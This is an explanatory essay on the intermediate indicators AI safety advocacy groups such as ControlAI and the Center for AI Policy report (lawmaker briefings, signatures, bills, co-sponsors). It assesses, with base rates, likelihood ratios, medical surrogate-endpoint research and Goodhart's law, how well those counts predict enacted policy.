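# Intermediate indicators of AI safety advocacy progress and how well they predict enacted policy

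## What advocacy groups count before a law is passed

AI safety advocacy groups campaign for laws that would make advanced artificial intelligence less likely to cause large-scale harm. Such laws are rare and slow to pass, so in the meantime the groups report how many lawmakers they have met, how many have signed a statement, which bills legislators have introduced, and how many colleagues have backed those bills. Each of these is an intermediate indicator, something a campaign can count and report before a policy becomes law as a sign that enactment is now more likely. How well an indicator predicts enactment is a separate question from who deserves credit for a law and whether the law is a good one.

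A campaign may work for years without getting a law passed, but in that time its donors have to decide whether to renew their grants, its staff have to plan the next quarter, and journalists have to judge whether it is news. In *Refining advocacy assessment*, Buffardi, Hearn and Tilley (2017) drew on their work with campaigns on health, education, justice and similar causes. Over periods of four to ten years, those campaigns made large but partial gains, often building on groundwork from before the period under study. A funder judging a two-year grant could therefore see no gains, or see gains for which someone else had laid the groundwork. Guidance for evaluators has long criticized the usual measures as either too narrow and short-term, like a count of press citations, or too distant, like a change in legislation.

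### From activity to effect

Evaluators tend to describe a campaign as a chain of steps, each meant to lead to the next. In *Policy Advocacy Organizations*, Gen and Wright (2013) proposed a chain from inputs through activities to outcomes, and wrote that advocacy practice had outpaced theory. A slightly longer chain suits campaigns for legislation, running from activity to output, interim outcome, enacted policy, and finally effect in the world.

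A British bill of September 2026 shows the links. ControlAI, a non-profit, wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human abilities across nearly all tasks. The activity was its staff's work on a UK bill to do that, with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, as ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* records. The finished draft was an output, which is something a campaign itself does or produces. On 8 September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill in the House of Commons. This was an interim outcome, a change in someone else that the campaign seeks on the way to policy. Enacted policy is a law or binding rule that has completed its passage, and introduction is only the first step. The effect in the world would be that nobody builds superintelligence. A British statute alone could not secure this, which is presumably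 why the draft also commits the government to seek an international agreement.

*Evaluating advocacy* (Naeve, Fischer-Mackey and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of the steps that lead from advocacy to policy. Advocates first study the policy and map likely supporters and opponents, then recruit allies. Together they address the public and policymakers to build what evaluators call public will and political will. Some politicians become champions, who draw attention to the problem and negotiate the content of the new policy. A legislature or an executive adopts it, and officials carry it out. Naeve and colleagues state that this sequence depends on the message reaching its intended audience, other organisations caring enough to spend time and money on the problem, and politicians being in some way answerable to the public. If one of these assumptions fails, counts of the earlier steps can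 keep rising while the later steps don't happen. For example, a campaign might brief more lawmakers every month without bringing a law any closer, because none of them decides what the legislature votes on.

At least as of 2017, there was little evidence for the chain. Naeve and colleagues reviewed 56 impact evaluations of advocacy and found none that tested a campaign to change policy against its theory of how the change would come about. The evaluations that used such methods all dealt with attempts to change how individuals or groups behave. Coffman and Beer (2015), in *The Advocacy Strategy Framework*, also caution that advocacy is neither predictable nor linear, and they designed their planning tool to avoid the usual row of boxes and arrows. The chain is therefore best read as what campaigners expect to happen.

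It is still useful for sorting the indicators. What matters is who has to act before the number goes up.

| Indicator | Who has to act | Place on the chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meetings with lawmakers | The campaign, plus an office willing to receive it | Output |
| Messages from constituents | Members of the public, often through the campaign's online tool | Interim outcome (in the public); the tool is an output |
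| Signed statements | Lawmakers | Interim outcome |
| Bills introduced | A legislator | Interim outcome; a draft by the campaign is an output |
| Co-sponsors | Legislators who formally add their names to a colleague's bill | Interim outcome |
| Testimony | A committee that invites witnesses, and the witness | Output for the witness's group; the hearing can be an interim outcome |
| Media mentions | Reporters and editors | Interim outcome; an opinion piece by the campaign's staff is an output |

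A campaign can raise its outputs by working harder or hiring. It has less direct control over interim outcomes, so evaluators usually give them more weight. But the table does not rank the indicators by how well they predict a law, which would require a different kind of evidence. One MP acting alone can introduce a bill, and a meeting with the right minister may matter more than fifty signatures.

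### The groups and their counts

Most of the figures come from five groups. ControlAI briefs individual lawmakers in the UK, the United States, Canada and Germany on the risk of human extinction from superintelligence, and asks them to support its campaign publicly. Its best-known figure is its supporter tally, a published count of the UK parliamentarians who have signed its statement (125 by May 2026). The Center for AI Policy lobbied the US Congress from 2023 to 2025 for mandatory safety audits of the most capable AI models, and closed when it ran out of money. The Future of Life Institute runs its own campaigns and gives grants to other groups, including Encode, a grassroots-leaning US organisation that works on federal and state bills. Encode backed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. PauseAI wants a treaty to halt the development of the most advanced AI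 until people know how to keep it safe. Its US branch has local groups of volunteers who learn to lobby their own representatives.

The five groups do not all want the same law. The Center for AI Policy's lobbyists found that congressional staff tended to stare blankly and end the meeting quickly when they talked about a ban, whereas talking about audits got them invited back. A group that asks for less should, other things equal, collect more meetings and more names. It is therefore hard to compare a large count for a mild request with a small count for a drastic one, even when both groups label the result "support".

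Groups also classify the same event differently. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, credits the organisation's work with leading to a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. Tegmark and Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute were among the witnesses. Their testimony is an output for the institute because its own people gave it. The hearings are an interim outcome for ControlAI because Canadian legislators did something that it wanted and that, by its account, they would not otherwise have done. ControlAI's own staff also testified, which is an output for ControlAI. Both groups could reasonably list the hearings among their results, but a donor who added up the two lists would count the hearings twice.

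In their own evaluations, Buffardi and colleagues found that the same event served as a tactic in one campaign and as the goal in another. They also noticed that decision-makers are often advocates themselves. A politician who already champions a cause may give outside groups access and then use their pressure to win over colleagues. The campaign's interim outcome is then partly the politician's own project, and the politician might have gone ahead anyway. This is a serious problem for assigning credit, but it matters less for prediction, because a determined champion may make a law more likely whoever did the persuading.

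### What stands between a bill and a law

In the UK, the government controls most of the House of Commons' time and introduces almost all the bills that pass. A bill goes through a first reading, a second reading, a committee stage, a report stage and a third reading in one House, then through the same stages in the other. The two Houses then agree on any amendments, and the bill receives Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2023) lists these stages for a bill that Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced in November 2023.

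Sobel introduced a private member's bill, which is a bill from an MP or peer who is not a minister. Such bills very rarely become law, which Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* attributes to limited parliamentary time and a lack of government support. Many sponsors introduce them to raise awareness of an issue, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) points out. Sobel used a weaker type, the ten minute rule bill, which an MP introduces after a short speech and which has no guaranteed time for its later stages. Within days, the government said it did not support the bill. For a British campaign, then, ministers' views matter far more than the number of other MPs who agree, unless that number becomes large enough to change ministers' minds.

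Power in the US Congress is more dispersed. Any member of the House or the Senate can introduce a bill, but it normally goes first to a committee, and most bills never leave committee. Those that do still need the leaders of the chamber to schedule a vote. Both chambers must pass the same text, and the president can veto it. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported for the Associated Press on a bill by Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that faced several of these barriers. Employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass because Republicans controlled Congress, lawmakers had failed to agree on much milder rules, and President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight.

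State bills can move much faster than federal ones, or stop just as early. State Senator Mary Edly-Allen sponsored two such bills in Illinois in 2026. The first, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), began in the Senate on 3 February, moved from one committee to another that month, and then had until 27 March to get out of committee. The second, SB 315, would require large AI developers to hire outside auditors and to report on catastrophic risks. Edly-Allen and her colleagues announced it on 13 May, and Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* gives the Senate vote as 52 to 5. The bill still had to pass the Illinois House and avoid a veto by the governor. A campaign that reported only "two bills introduced in Illinois" would be accurate, but a forecaster would also need to know how far each bill had advanced.

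### Who uses the figures

Journalists use counts as evidence that an idea has a following. When ControlAI published a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back Sobel's bill, Stan (2026) opened *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* with the number of MPs and peers who had signed and noted that 15 were former ministers. The headline gave both the count and the government's refusal, which campaigns' own summaries seldom do.

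Lawmakers' offices also care who supports a bill, because few want to spend effort on one that will fail. The Center for AI Policy's lobbyists found that one of the most common questions in their meetings was what some other group thought of the proposal. A list of supporters partly answers that question, so it may help to create the support it measures, depending on who is on it.

Campaigners use these figures to guide their work. ControlAI treats its lobbying as a funnel from first contact to briefing, signature, public statement and action in parliament, so its managers can see at which step lawmakers drop out. They also use the results to decide where to go next, and Andrea describes the UK as a proof of concept for the work in other countries. It is less clear how much such data change what campaigners do. Buffardi and colleagues found that experienced advocates seldom switch tactics,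 because their skills and values limit them to a few. More often they change whom they approach and how they present the argument.

Funding decisions rely most heavily on these figures. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026), by lgonza and a co-author, compares how quickly ControlAI signed up parliamentarians with the record of eight other UK campaigns. It concludes that further funding for ControlAI is among the most cost-effective options for people worried about extinction from superintelligence. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and they disclose the conflict of interest. Their recommendation depends on parliamentary support turning into enacted policy. The comparison of sign-up rates does not test this, and they acknowledge that it remains to be seen.

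Other donors have less information. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* is a guide to US groups whose tax status lets them lobby freely but gives donors no deduction. One reader of the guide complained that it was hard to tell which groups were most effective, and asked for advice. Someone replied with two groups they felt good about, based on "a decent understanding of some of the space". Professional grantmakers have tried to be more systematic. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* presents a method that Redstone, a consultancy, developed after reviewing about a dozen earlier models, to make funders' intuitive judgments less biased.

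Buffardi and colleagues doubt that evaluations can often determine whether to keep funding a campaign. Long-term goals stay the same while the threshold for a "win" changes, and most campaigns end up somewhere between success and failure, where the evidence doesn't show whether to stop or expand. They think evaluators do better with a narrower question, such as which tactics have worked less well and with whom. Many evaluations aim both to demonstrate progress and to learn from it, but in their experience demonstrating progress often takes priority, particularly when an outside funder is paying.

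## How to test whether an indicator predicts policy

A donor who renews a grant because a campaign has signed up 100 lawmakers is assuming that a law is more likely after 100 signatures than after ten. That may be true, but it needs evidence. For decades, psychologists have studied how well test scores predict job performance, and medical researchers have studied how well early measurements predict whether a drug keeps patients alive. Their methods carry over to advocacy fairly well, although advocacy provides far less data.

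### What a count measures and what it predicts

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) distinguishes predictive validity from construct validity. To study predictive validity, an investigator gives a test, later measures the outcome of interest, and computes the correlation. For an advocacy indicator, predictive validity is how much knowing its value improves a forecast of enacted policy. Construct validity is whether the indicator measures what people claim it measures. For example, campaigners usually present an MP's signature on a statement about superintelligence as support for a ban, but the MP might have signed because a constituent asked, the wording was mild, or a friend had already signed.

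Cronbach and Meehl describe a test whose scores correlate at 0.5 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Researchers can use that correlation to forecast sweating without interpreting what the test measures. Claiming that it measures proneness to anxiety does require interpretation, because it might measure academic ambition instead. A researcher can check what else correlates with the scores. If students with high scores also seem tense to their friends, and the scores are unrelated to career aims, anxiety becomes the better explanation. The same check would work for signatures. If they measure support for a ban, signatories should speak and vote for one more often than other members of their party do, and they should not be people who sign nearly everything.

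An indicator can have either kind of validity without the other. As Cronbach and Meehl point out, an employer has no interest in whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but a score on a block test may still predict something useful. Similarly, the number of lobbyists AI companies hire to fight a bill measures opposition, but it could predict enactment if companies only spend money fighting bills they expect to advance. Conversely, a secret ballot of backbench MPs might measure support for a ban almost perfectly but predict very little, because ministers control the parliamentary timetable. Evidence that lawmakers mean what they sign is therefore not by itself evidence that a law will follow. Even insincere signatures might predict enactment if lawmakers tend to join causes they think are about to win.

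### From a base rate to a forecast

A forecast should start from the base rate, which is the share of comparable cases that end in enactment, before the forecaster considers anything particular to the case. The indicator then moves the forecast up or down by an amount that depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the indicator appears before success than before failure. The rule uses odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

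posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base rate, and the posterior odds are the forecast after seeing the indicator.

Here is an invented example. Suppose that one campaign in 100 gets its law, and that some indicator appears before 80% of successes and 20% of failures. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 20, or 4. The prior odds are 1 to 99, so the posterior odds are 4 to 99, which is a probability of 4 in 103, or about 3.9%. The same sum is easier to follow with 1,000 imaginary campaigns:

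| | Law enacted | No law | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indicator seen | 8 | 198 | 206 |
| Indicator not seen | 2 | 792 | 794 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Of the 206 campaigns with the indicator, eight succeed, or about 4%. That is much lower than a reader might guess from knowing only that 80% of winning campaigns had shown the indicator. The rate is low because failures are so common that the fifth of them that show the indicator far outnumber the successes. Even so, the indicator nearly quadruples the probability of a law, and its absence cuts the probability to about 0.25%. An indicator would need a likelihood ratio of 99 to bring this campaign to an even chance.

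With a base rate of one in five, the same ratio of 4 would give a probability of 50%. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) gives a medical example, a blood test for prostate cancer that is positive in 72% of men with the disease and 7% of men without it, a ratio of about 10. If 80% of 80-year-old men with a certain complaint have the cancer, a positive result raises the probability to about 97%. For a 25-year-old with an assumed prior probability of 0.5%, the same result leaves it below 5%. Base rates also differ greatly between types of bill, as the section on bill introductions describes, so a forecaster has to decide what kind of bill a campaign is backing before concluding much from its signatures.

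Most advocacy indicators are counts, so the analyst also has to choose how high a count must be to qualify. As with a medical test, a higher cut-off for signatures should miss more of the campaigns that go on to win but raise fewer false alarms. Nearly every serious campaign might reach ten signatures, so reaching ten would barely distinguish winners from losers. Very few would reach 300, but those few might do much better than the rest. The analyst should set the cut-off before looking at which campaigns won, because in a small sample it is easy to find a number that separates winners from losers by chance.

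The ratio also has to reflect what the forecaster already knows. If ministers announce that they will back a bill and 80 MPs then sign up, the signatures are a sign of success, but they add little information to the announcement. An indicator is most useful when it appears early and adds to what is already known.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Testing whether a drug prevents deaths requires enrolling many patients and following them for a long time. To save time and money, researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. A measurement used in place of the outcome patients care about is called a surrogate endpoint. Campaigns use counts of signatures or meetings in a similar way when the laws they seek are years away.

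A surrogate can improve while patients get worse. Some survivors of heart attacks have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Doctors knew that these beats were a risk factor for sudden death, but nobody knew whether treating them reduced the risk, according to a *Preliminary report* (1989) on the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. The drugs did suppress the extra beats, and hundreds of thousands of patients a year were taking them, according to DeMets, Psaty and Fleming's *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*. The trial took patients whose extra beats responded to a drug and randomly assigned them to continue with it or take a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported. The extra beats were a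 sign of higher risk, but suppressing them with these drugs raised the risk further.

In the same year, Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set out what a measurement must do to deserve the name of surrogate. A test of whether two treatments differ in their effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true outcome. Prentice turned this into two main conditions. Write λ for the rate at which the true outcome occurs at time t, S for the history of the surrogate up to then, and x for the treatment that the patient receives:

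λ(t; S) ≠ λ(t)

λ(t; S, x) = λ(t; S)

The first line requires the surrogate to carry some information about the outcome. The second requires the surrogate to capture the treatment's whole effect on the risk of death, so that once we know the surrogate's history, knowing which treatment the patient had adds no information about that risk. The heart drugs cannot have met this second condition. If fewer extra beats meant a lower risk regardless of treatment, patients on the drugs would have died less often than the others. They died more often, so the drugs must have done harm by some other route.

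Prentice also gave an example that shows how demanding the second condition is. Researchers wanted to use diagnoses of advanced breast cancer as a surrogate for deaths in screening trials. The definition of "advanced" had to be broad enough that cancers outside it posed almost no risk of death, but narrow enough that a woman with such a diagnosis had the same risk whether or not she had been screened. Meeting one requirement makes the other harder to meet. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, a review of statistical methods, describes Prentice's standard as very high and probably unrealistic. Many later methods estimate how much of a treatment's effect a surrogate captures, without requiring it to capture the whole effect.

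To apply this to advocacy, let the campaign be the treatment, the number of signatures the surrogate, and a law the true outcome. The first condition is that laws follow more often when more lawmakers have signed. The second is that, for any given number of signatures, the chance of a law is the same whether a campaign spent two years collecting them or the lawmakers came forward on their own. The second condition seems unlikely to hold exactly, because a lawmaker who came forward unprompted probably cares about the issue and will put effort into it, whereas one who signed at the end of a friendly briefing may never think about it again. Similarly, for meetings to work as a surrogate, a meeting that a campaign got by emailing an office eight times would have to be as likely to lead to a law as one that the lawmaker requested.

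DeMets and colleagues list several ways a measurement that correlates with an outcome can fail as a surrogate for it, and each has a plausible equivalent in politics. The measurement may not lie on the path by which the disease does harm, just as signatures may play no part in how ministers decide. The disease may also do harm by paths the measurement doesn't capture, and a government might likewise ban something after a disaster despite hardly any signatures. Finally, the treatment may have side effects. A campaign that gains 50 signatures but provokes an industry into organising against it could reduce the chance of a law.

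A surrogate that works for one treatment may not work for another. Prentice notes that blood pressure may be a reasonable surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, evidence that signatures gathered in face-to-face briefings tend to precede laws would not validate signatures gathered by mass email, and it would be even weaker evidence about a different request or parliament.

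### Predicting a law and causing one

A forecaster needs only an indicator that laws tend to follow, whatever the reason. A donor who wants to know whether a campaign is making a law more likely needs one that meets Prentice's stricter standard, because the donor is paying to change the indicator in the hope that the chance of a law will change with it.

An indicator can predict outcomes in individual cases but be a weaker guide to whether an intervention improves them, as research on cancer drugs shows. Patients whose tumours shrink under treatment live longer than those whose tumours do not, so shrinkage is a useful sign for an individual patient. But DeMets and colleagues describe a review of 24 randomised trials of checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack tumours, in which the correlation between a drug's effect on tumour shrinkage and its effect on survival was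 only 0.57 (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.89). Similarly, bills with many co-sponsors could pass more often than bills with few, even if recruiting 20 extra co-sponsors does little to help a bill pass.

When an indicator predicts a law, something else often drives both. Suppose an AI system causes a serious accident that leads the news for a month. MPs sign statements, reporters write articles, and ministers start drafting legislation. The signatures predict the law because the accident produced both. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a simple model of this, in which the metric and the goal each equal a shared cause plus their own random error. The two are correlated across all cases, but uncorrelated among cases where the shared cause has the same value. In the example, if two months had equally alarming news, the one with more signatures would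 be no more likely to lead to a law. If a campaign doubled its staff and its signatures in a quiet month, the chance of a law would not change.

One partial check is whether support also grew among lawmakers the campaign never contacted. If it grew just as fast among them, support would probably have grown without the campaign.

Forecasters can't ignore causes altogether either, because an indicator's past record becomes a less reliable guide as campaigns get better at producing the indicator. Suppose the likelihood ratio for signed statements comes from a period when most lawmakers signed on their own initiative. If campaigns then learn how to obtain signatures efficiently, failing campaigns will have plenty of them too, and the old ratio will be too high.

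### Why good tests are scarce

The most basic obstacle is that few laws exist to test indicators against. In another invented example, suppose five laws on advanced AI had passed and an indicator had appeared before four of them. The observed rate would be 80%, but a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 28% to over 99%. If the indicator also appeared before 20% of failures, the likelihood ratio could be anywhere from about 1.4, which is nearly worthless, to about 5. Medical researchers faced a milder form of this problem. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain that statisticians soon realised they needed a lot of data to evaluate a surrogate, and began pooling results from many trials. Nobody can run dozens of randomised trials of campaigns to ban superintelligence. The closest substitute is to pool campaigns on other subjects, which raises the question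 of how similar they are to AI campaigns.

Selective reporting makes the problem worse. Campaigns and their funders have more reason to write up wins than losses, and wins alone show only how often an indicator appeared before success. If it appeared in 80% of wins and 80% of losses, the ratio is 1 and the indicator is useless. Most ideas for laws never have a campaign behind them, so they gather no signatures and go nowhere. Almost any indicator would look impressive if winning campaigns were compared with those ideas. A fairer test would compare them with serious campaigns that lost. It would also need a deadline, because a campaign with no law after five years may have one after twenty.

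Political conditions also change. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011), the political scientist Steven Teles and former Senate aide Mark Schmitt recall that flooding Congress with phone calls was an effective way to show mass support until every group did it, when it became almost useless. They also point to the US tax reform of 1986, which passed when parties were weak, committees were strong and coalitions across party lines were common. Lessons from that period would make little sense in a Congress of disciplined, polarised parties. An analyst who goes back 40 years to find enough laws therefore gets a larger but less relevant sample.

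The last obstacle is that using an indicator can make it less reliable. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control or, in the popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several mechanisms behind this, and advocacy is vulnerable to all of them.

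The mildest problem with using an indicator to choose campaigns arises even when everyone behaves honestly. If a count equals a campaign's real progress plus some luck, a donor who picks the campaign with the highest count tends to pick a lucky one. If progress and luck vary equally and follow a bell curve, only half of the winner's lead over the average would be real. A second problem affects extreme values. Evidence from campaigns with five to 50 signatures may not apply to one with 300, which has presumably signed up its natural allies and moved on to people who care less.

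Other forms involve someone acting on the number directly. A campaign under pressure to show growth can soften its statement until more lawmakers will sign it, or arrange meetings with the offices that agree most readily. This raises the count without changing anything else, and it can happen without anyone being dishonest. The social scientist Donald Campbell similarly observed that the more people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts whatever it was meant to monitor. This suggests that an indicator is most trustworthy when no grant depends on it, which is rarely true of the figures that campaigns choose to publish.

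### Trained judgement or measurement

Teles and Schmitt argue that difficulties like these are a reason not to evaluate advocacy by formula. The usual methods suit services such as food banks, which can show visible results nearly every day. An advocacy campaign may show nothing for years and then succeed suddenly, while its opponents keep adapting and a dozen other groups work on the same issue. They conclude that evaluation is a craft that depends on trained judgement, like that of an intelligence analyst weighing incomplete reports from biased sources. They advise funders to spread their money across many projects, judge the whole portfolio over a long period, and pay more attention to how well organisations adapt than to individual projects.

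Teles and Schmitt's main evidence is a comparison of two American campaigns. After failing in the early 1990s, advocates of health care reform worked out policy details, brought potential opponents such as small business into discussions, and invested hundreds of millions of dollars in research, media work and organising. Congress passed their law in 2010. Advocates of cap and trade, a system of tradable limits on carbon emissions, campaigned in much the same way for more than a decade. They had a former vice president with an Oscar-winning film, well-funded environmental groups united behind one policy, and substantial support from large companies, but their legislation never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt allow that the difference may have been mainly "dumb luck", and think most campaigns turn out more like cap and trade.

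Teles and Schmitt apply the same reasoning to interim targets. A plan for national reform might promise a state ballot victory, a set number of co-sponsors or a modest first law. Funders like such plans because they resemble a business's path to profit, but Teles and Schmitt consider them "at best loose guides". A state victory may be a one-off. A modest law can convince politicians that they have dealt with the problem and leave grassroots campaigners too tired to continue, and early success can alert the opposition. If modest laws had these effects often enough, their likelihood ratio would fall below 1, and passing a weak AI bill would be a sign that a strong one had become less likely.

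The comparison of a failure and a success with similarly impressive indicators helps correct for the selection of success stories, but it can't establish how well those indicators predict policy. Two campaigns can show that money and a broad coalition do not guarantee a law, but estimating a likelihood ratio requires many more. Teles and Schmitt also chose the two cases, and the political theorist Peter Levine, who admired their article, noted in *how to evaluate advocacy* that it is largely free of data. Levine also mentions a book by Jeffrey Berry and four colleagues. *Lobbying and Policy Change* found that money explains only about 5% of the variation in outcomes. That agrees with Teles and Schmitt's scepticism about resources, but it comes from the kind of systematic measurement that they thought had little to offer evaluators of particular projects.

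Luck is also a weaker objection to forecasting than to evaluation. Looking back on the article in *A shield not a sword*, an interview published by the consultancy Firetail, Teles compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers and a spin every day. Taken literally, that would mean a chance of success of about 1.8% a year, or 17% over ten years. At those odds, it would be foolish to judge a strategy by whether it won. But it may still be possible to tell which campaigns have better chances, just as an insurer can work out which houses are at greater risk of fire without knowing which will burn down. An indicator has predictive validity if it separates campaigns with a 2% chance of success from those with a 10% chance, even though most campaigns in both groups will fail.

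Marc Holley, Matthew Carr and Mindy Hightower King of the Walton Family Foundation replied with *Advocacy Isn't Soft*, also in Stanford Social Innovation Review. Teles and Schmitt had cited the same foundation as a model of funding organisations and trusting them to adapt. Holley, Carr and King argue that evaluators can hold advocacy to independently verifiable evidence. Each grantee starts with a logic model, a statement of how its activities should lead to results. It then sets performance measures that specify who will do what, by when, how much will change, and how the change will be verified. Grantees can amend the measures during the grant. They can also add a narrative to help interpret the findings, but it does not alter them.

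Their main case is the New Teacher Project, a non-profit that the foundation paid to produce reports on the quality of teaching. Arne Duncan, then the US education secretary, cited its 2009 report in a speech, and Holley and colleagues treat the citation as clear and objective evidence of impact. For a second report, the measures of success were media coverage and downloads. Anyone can check these facts, but doing so only confirms that the events happened. The article does not compare reports that ministers cited with reports they did not, or follow either kind through to enacted policy. Its evidence therefore supports the reliability of the counts but does not show whether they predict policy. Teles later gave downloads as an example of a "vanity metric".

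Still, the foundation's measures are written down in advance, with a date and a threshold, which makes them harder to reinterpret than trained judgement after a campaign has won or lost. If the foundation kept both the original and amended versions, and noted whether a law followed, its records on scores of grantees could be used to test whether the indicators predict policy.

The consultancy Redstone took a position between the two in its reply, *Assessing Advocacy*. Drawing on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Redstone argues that experts develop reliable intuition only where events are fairly regular and they get long practice at predicting them. Advocacy mostly lacks both, unlike chess. An advocate who has just won through a publicity campaign, for example, may overrate publicity from then on. Redstone therefore proposes that people score nine conditions, such as powerful champions and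 a mobilised public, and convert the scores into a probability of success. In one campaign to limit oil shale leasing, the scoring helped staff notice that the champions they were courting had no authority over the decision. Redstone concedes that its estimates have large margins of error and recommends comparing them with later outcomes. But the article illustrates the method with a few mostly favourable examples and does not report how a large set of its forecasts turned out.

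In the comments on Stanford Social Innovation Review's website, evaluators Julia Coffman and Tanya Beer objected to the original article, saying that their field had already developed many suitable tools. Teles and Schmitt responded by describing a logic model that offers evaluators 43 components to choose from. They argued that choosing components requires judgement and that evaluators should admit this. They added that most of the tools track positive steps and neglect opposing forces. This second point matters more for prediction, because a count of supporters alone omits the opposition, which also affects whether a bill passes.

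Evaluators' judgement and numerical indicators can be tested together. An experienced evaluator can write down the probability that a given law will pass by a given date, for enough campaigns that others can check the forecasts against the results. If about one in five of the campaigns given a 20% chance succeed, and the same pattern holds for other probabilities, the judgement is sound even if the evaluator cannot explain it. Researchers could then give some evaluators the campaign's signature and co-sponsor counts and withhold them from others. If the counts add information that a well-informed observer lacks, the first group's forecasts should be more accurate.

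## Meetings with lawmakers and messages from constituents

A campaign has more control over its counts of meetings and messages than over most other indicators. The counts may still be somewhat informative, since lawmakers have little time and don't meet with everyone who asks.

### How a meeting enters the count

ControlAI has described its work in the UK in more detail than most groups. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) explains how its staff got their meetings. García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with parliamentarians, first looked for people with a known interest in AI. This was slow, so ControlAI began emailing lawmakers it had never spoken to, kept following up with those who did not reply, and asked those it met to suggest colleagues. A briefing took about 45 minutes and included a request to publicly support the campaign's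 statement.

A lawmaker can accept such an invitation without agreeing to anything. About 80–85% of the parliamentarians in these early briefings were only somewhat familiar with AI, and many came because they had no other easy way to learn about it. MPs typically had three to five staff, many of whom worked mainly on constituents' problems. García Martínez also warned that parliamentarians are polite and won't tell a visitor that a meeting wasted their time. Their later actions were better evidence of support: signing the statement (about a third did at that stage, and about half by 2026), introducing a colleague, or offering to sponsor an event in Parliament.

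The total also depends on which meetings are counted. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026) breaks down more than 150 UK meetings held between September 2024 and February 2026. Of these, 140 were first briefings and the rest were follow-ups. A parliamentarian attended 126 of the first briefings, and only staff attended the other 14. The "140+ lawmakers" of the title therefore seem to include some whom ControlAI had reached only through their offices. The 2025 post listed eight staff-only meetings separately from its 70 lawmakers. Including the staff-only meetings makes the later total 11% larger.

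About 42% of the 140 briefings were with MPs (about 59 MPs, or 9% of the House of Commons), 35% with members of the House of Lords, and 22% with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The devolved legislatures cannot pass a law for the whole UK, so those meetings probably matter less for forecasting a British ban.

The reason a count is rising also matters. García Martínez says that once ControlAI had 40 to 50 supporters, those supporters began introducing colleagues and meetings became easier to get. If the same staff hold more meetings each month because more lawmakers agree to meet, interest is probably growing. Dividing the count by staff time therefore helps, but it makes differences between countries more obvious. The figures that lgonza and a co-author collected work out to about three meetings a month for each of ControlAI's UK advisers and about 11 for its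 one staff member in Canada. Canadian lawmakers may be easier to meet, or the British team may spend more time on other work, such as amendments.

Meeting counts can also change meaning when other people copy them. Torres (2026) offers volunteers a one-page card for a 30-minute meeting, with advice from "140+ congressional briefings". These were probably meetings with UK parliamentarians, since Torres used ControlAI's materials and the number matches ControlAI's British total, but most readers would take "congressional" to mean the US Congress.

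### Comparing the totals

By March 2026, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices, according to Andrea. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for mandatory safety audits, reported 406 congressional meetings in just under two years. These totals are not directly comparable because ControlAI counted lawmakers and offices, while the Center for AI Policy counted meetings.

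| Reported total | Unit | What it is out of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ControlAI: 279 lawmakers (March 2026) | A lawmaker | More than 3,000 seats in the legislatures of four countries |
| ControlAI: over 90 US offices (March 2026) | An office, often represented by staff | 535 offices of voting members |
| ControlAI: over 160 UK meetings (May 2026) | A meeting | No fixed total, because a lawmaker can have several |
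| Center for AI Policy: 406 (May 2025) | A meeting, mostly with staff | No fixed total, because a staffer can have several |

The figure of 279 roughly matches the totals for individual countries. ControlAI had held about 160 meetings in the UK and briefed just over 100 lawmakers across Canada and Germany combined and 18 members of Congress, which comes to about 280. The comparison is inexact because the dates differ and some of the UK meetings were follow-ups or with staff alone, but it suggests that most of the 279 were lawmakers whom ControlAI met in person.

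In Congress, ControlAI mostly met with staff. The 18 members it met make up about 3% of Congress, while the 90 offices make up about 17%, and a campaign could truthfully cite either figure. ControlAI's page on its US work gives totals of "over 100 members of Congress and staff" and 100+ briefings. Three staffers from one office who attend a single briefing could add three to a count of people, but only one to a count of offices or briefings.

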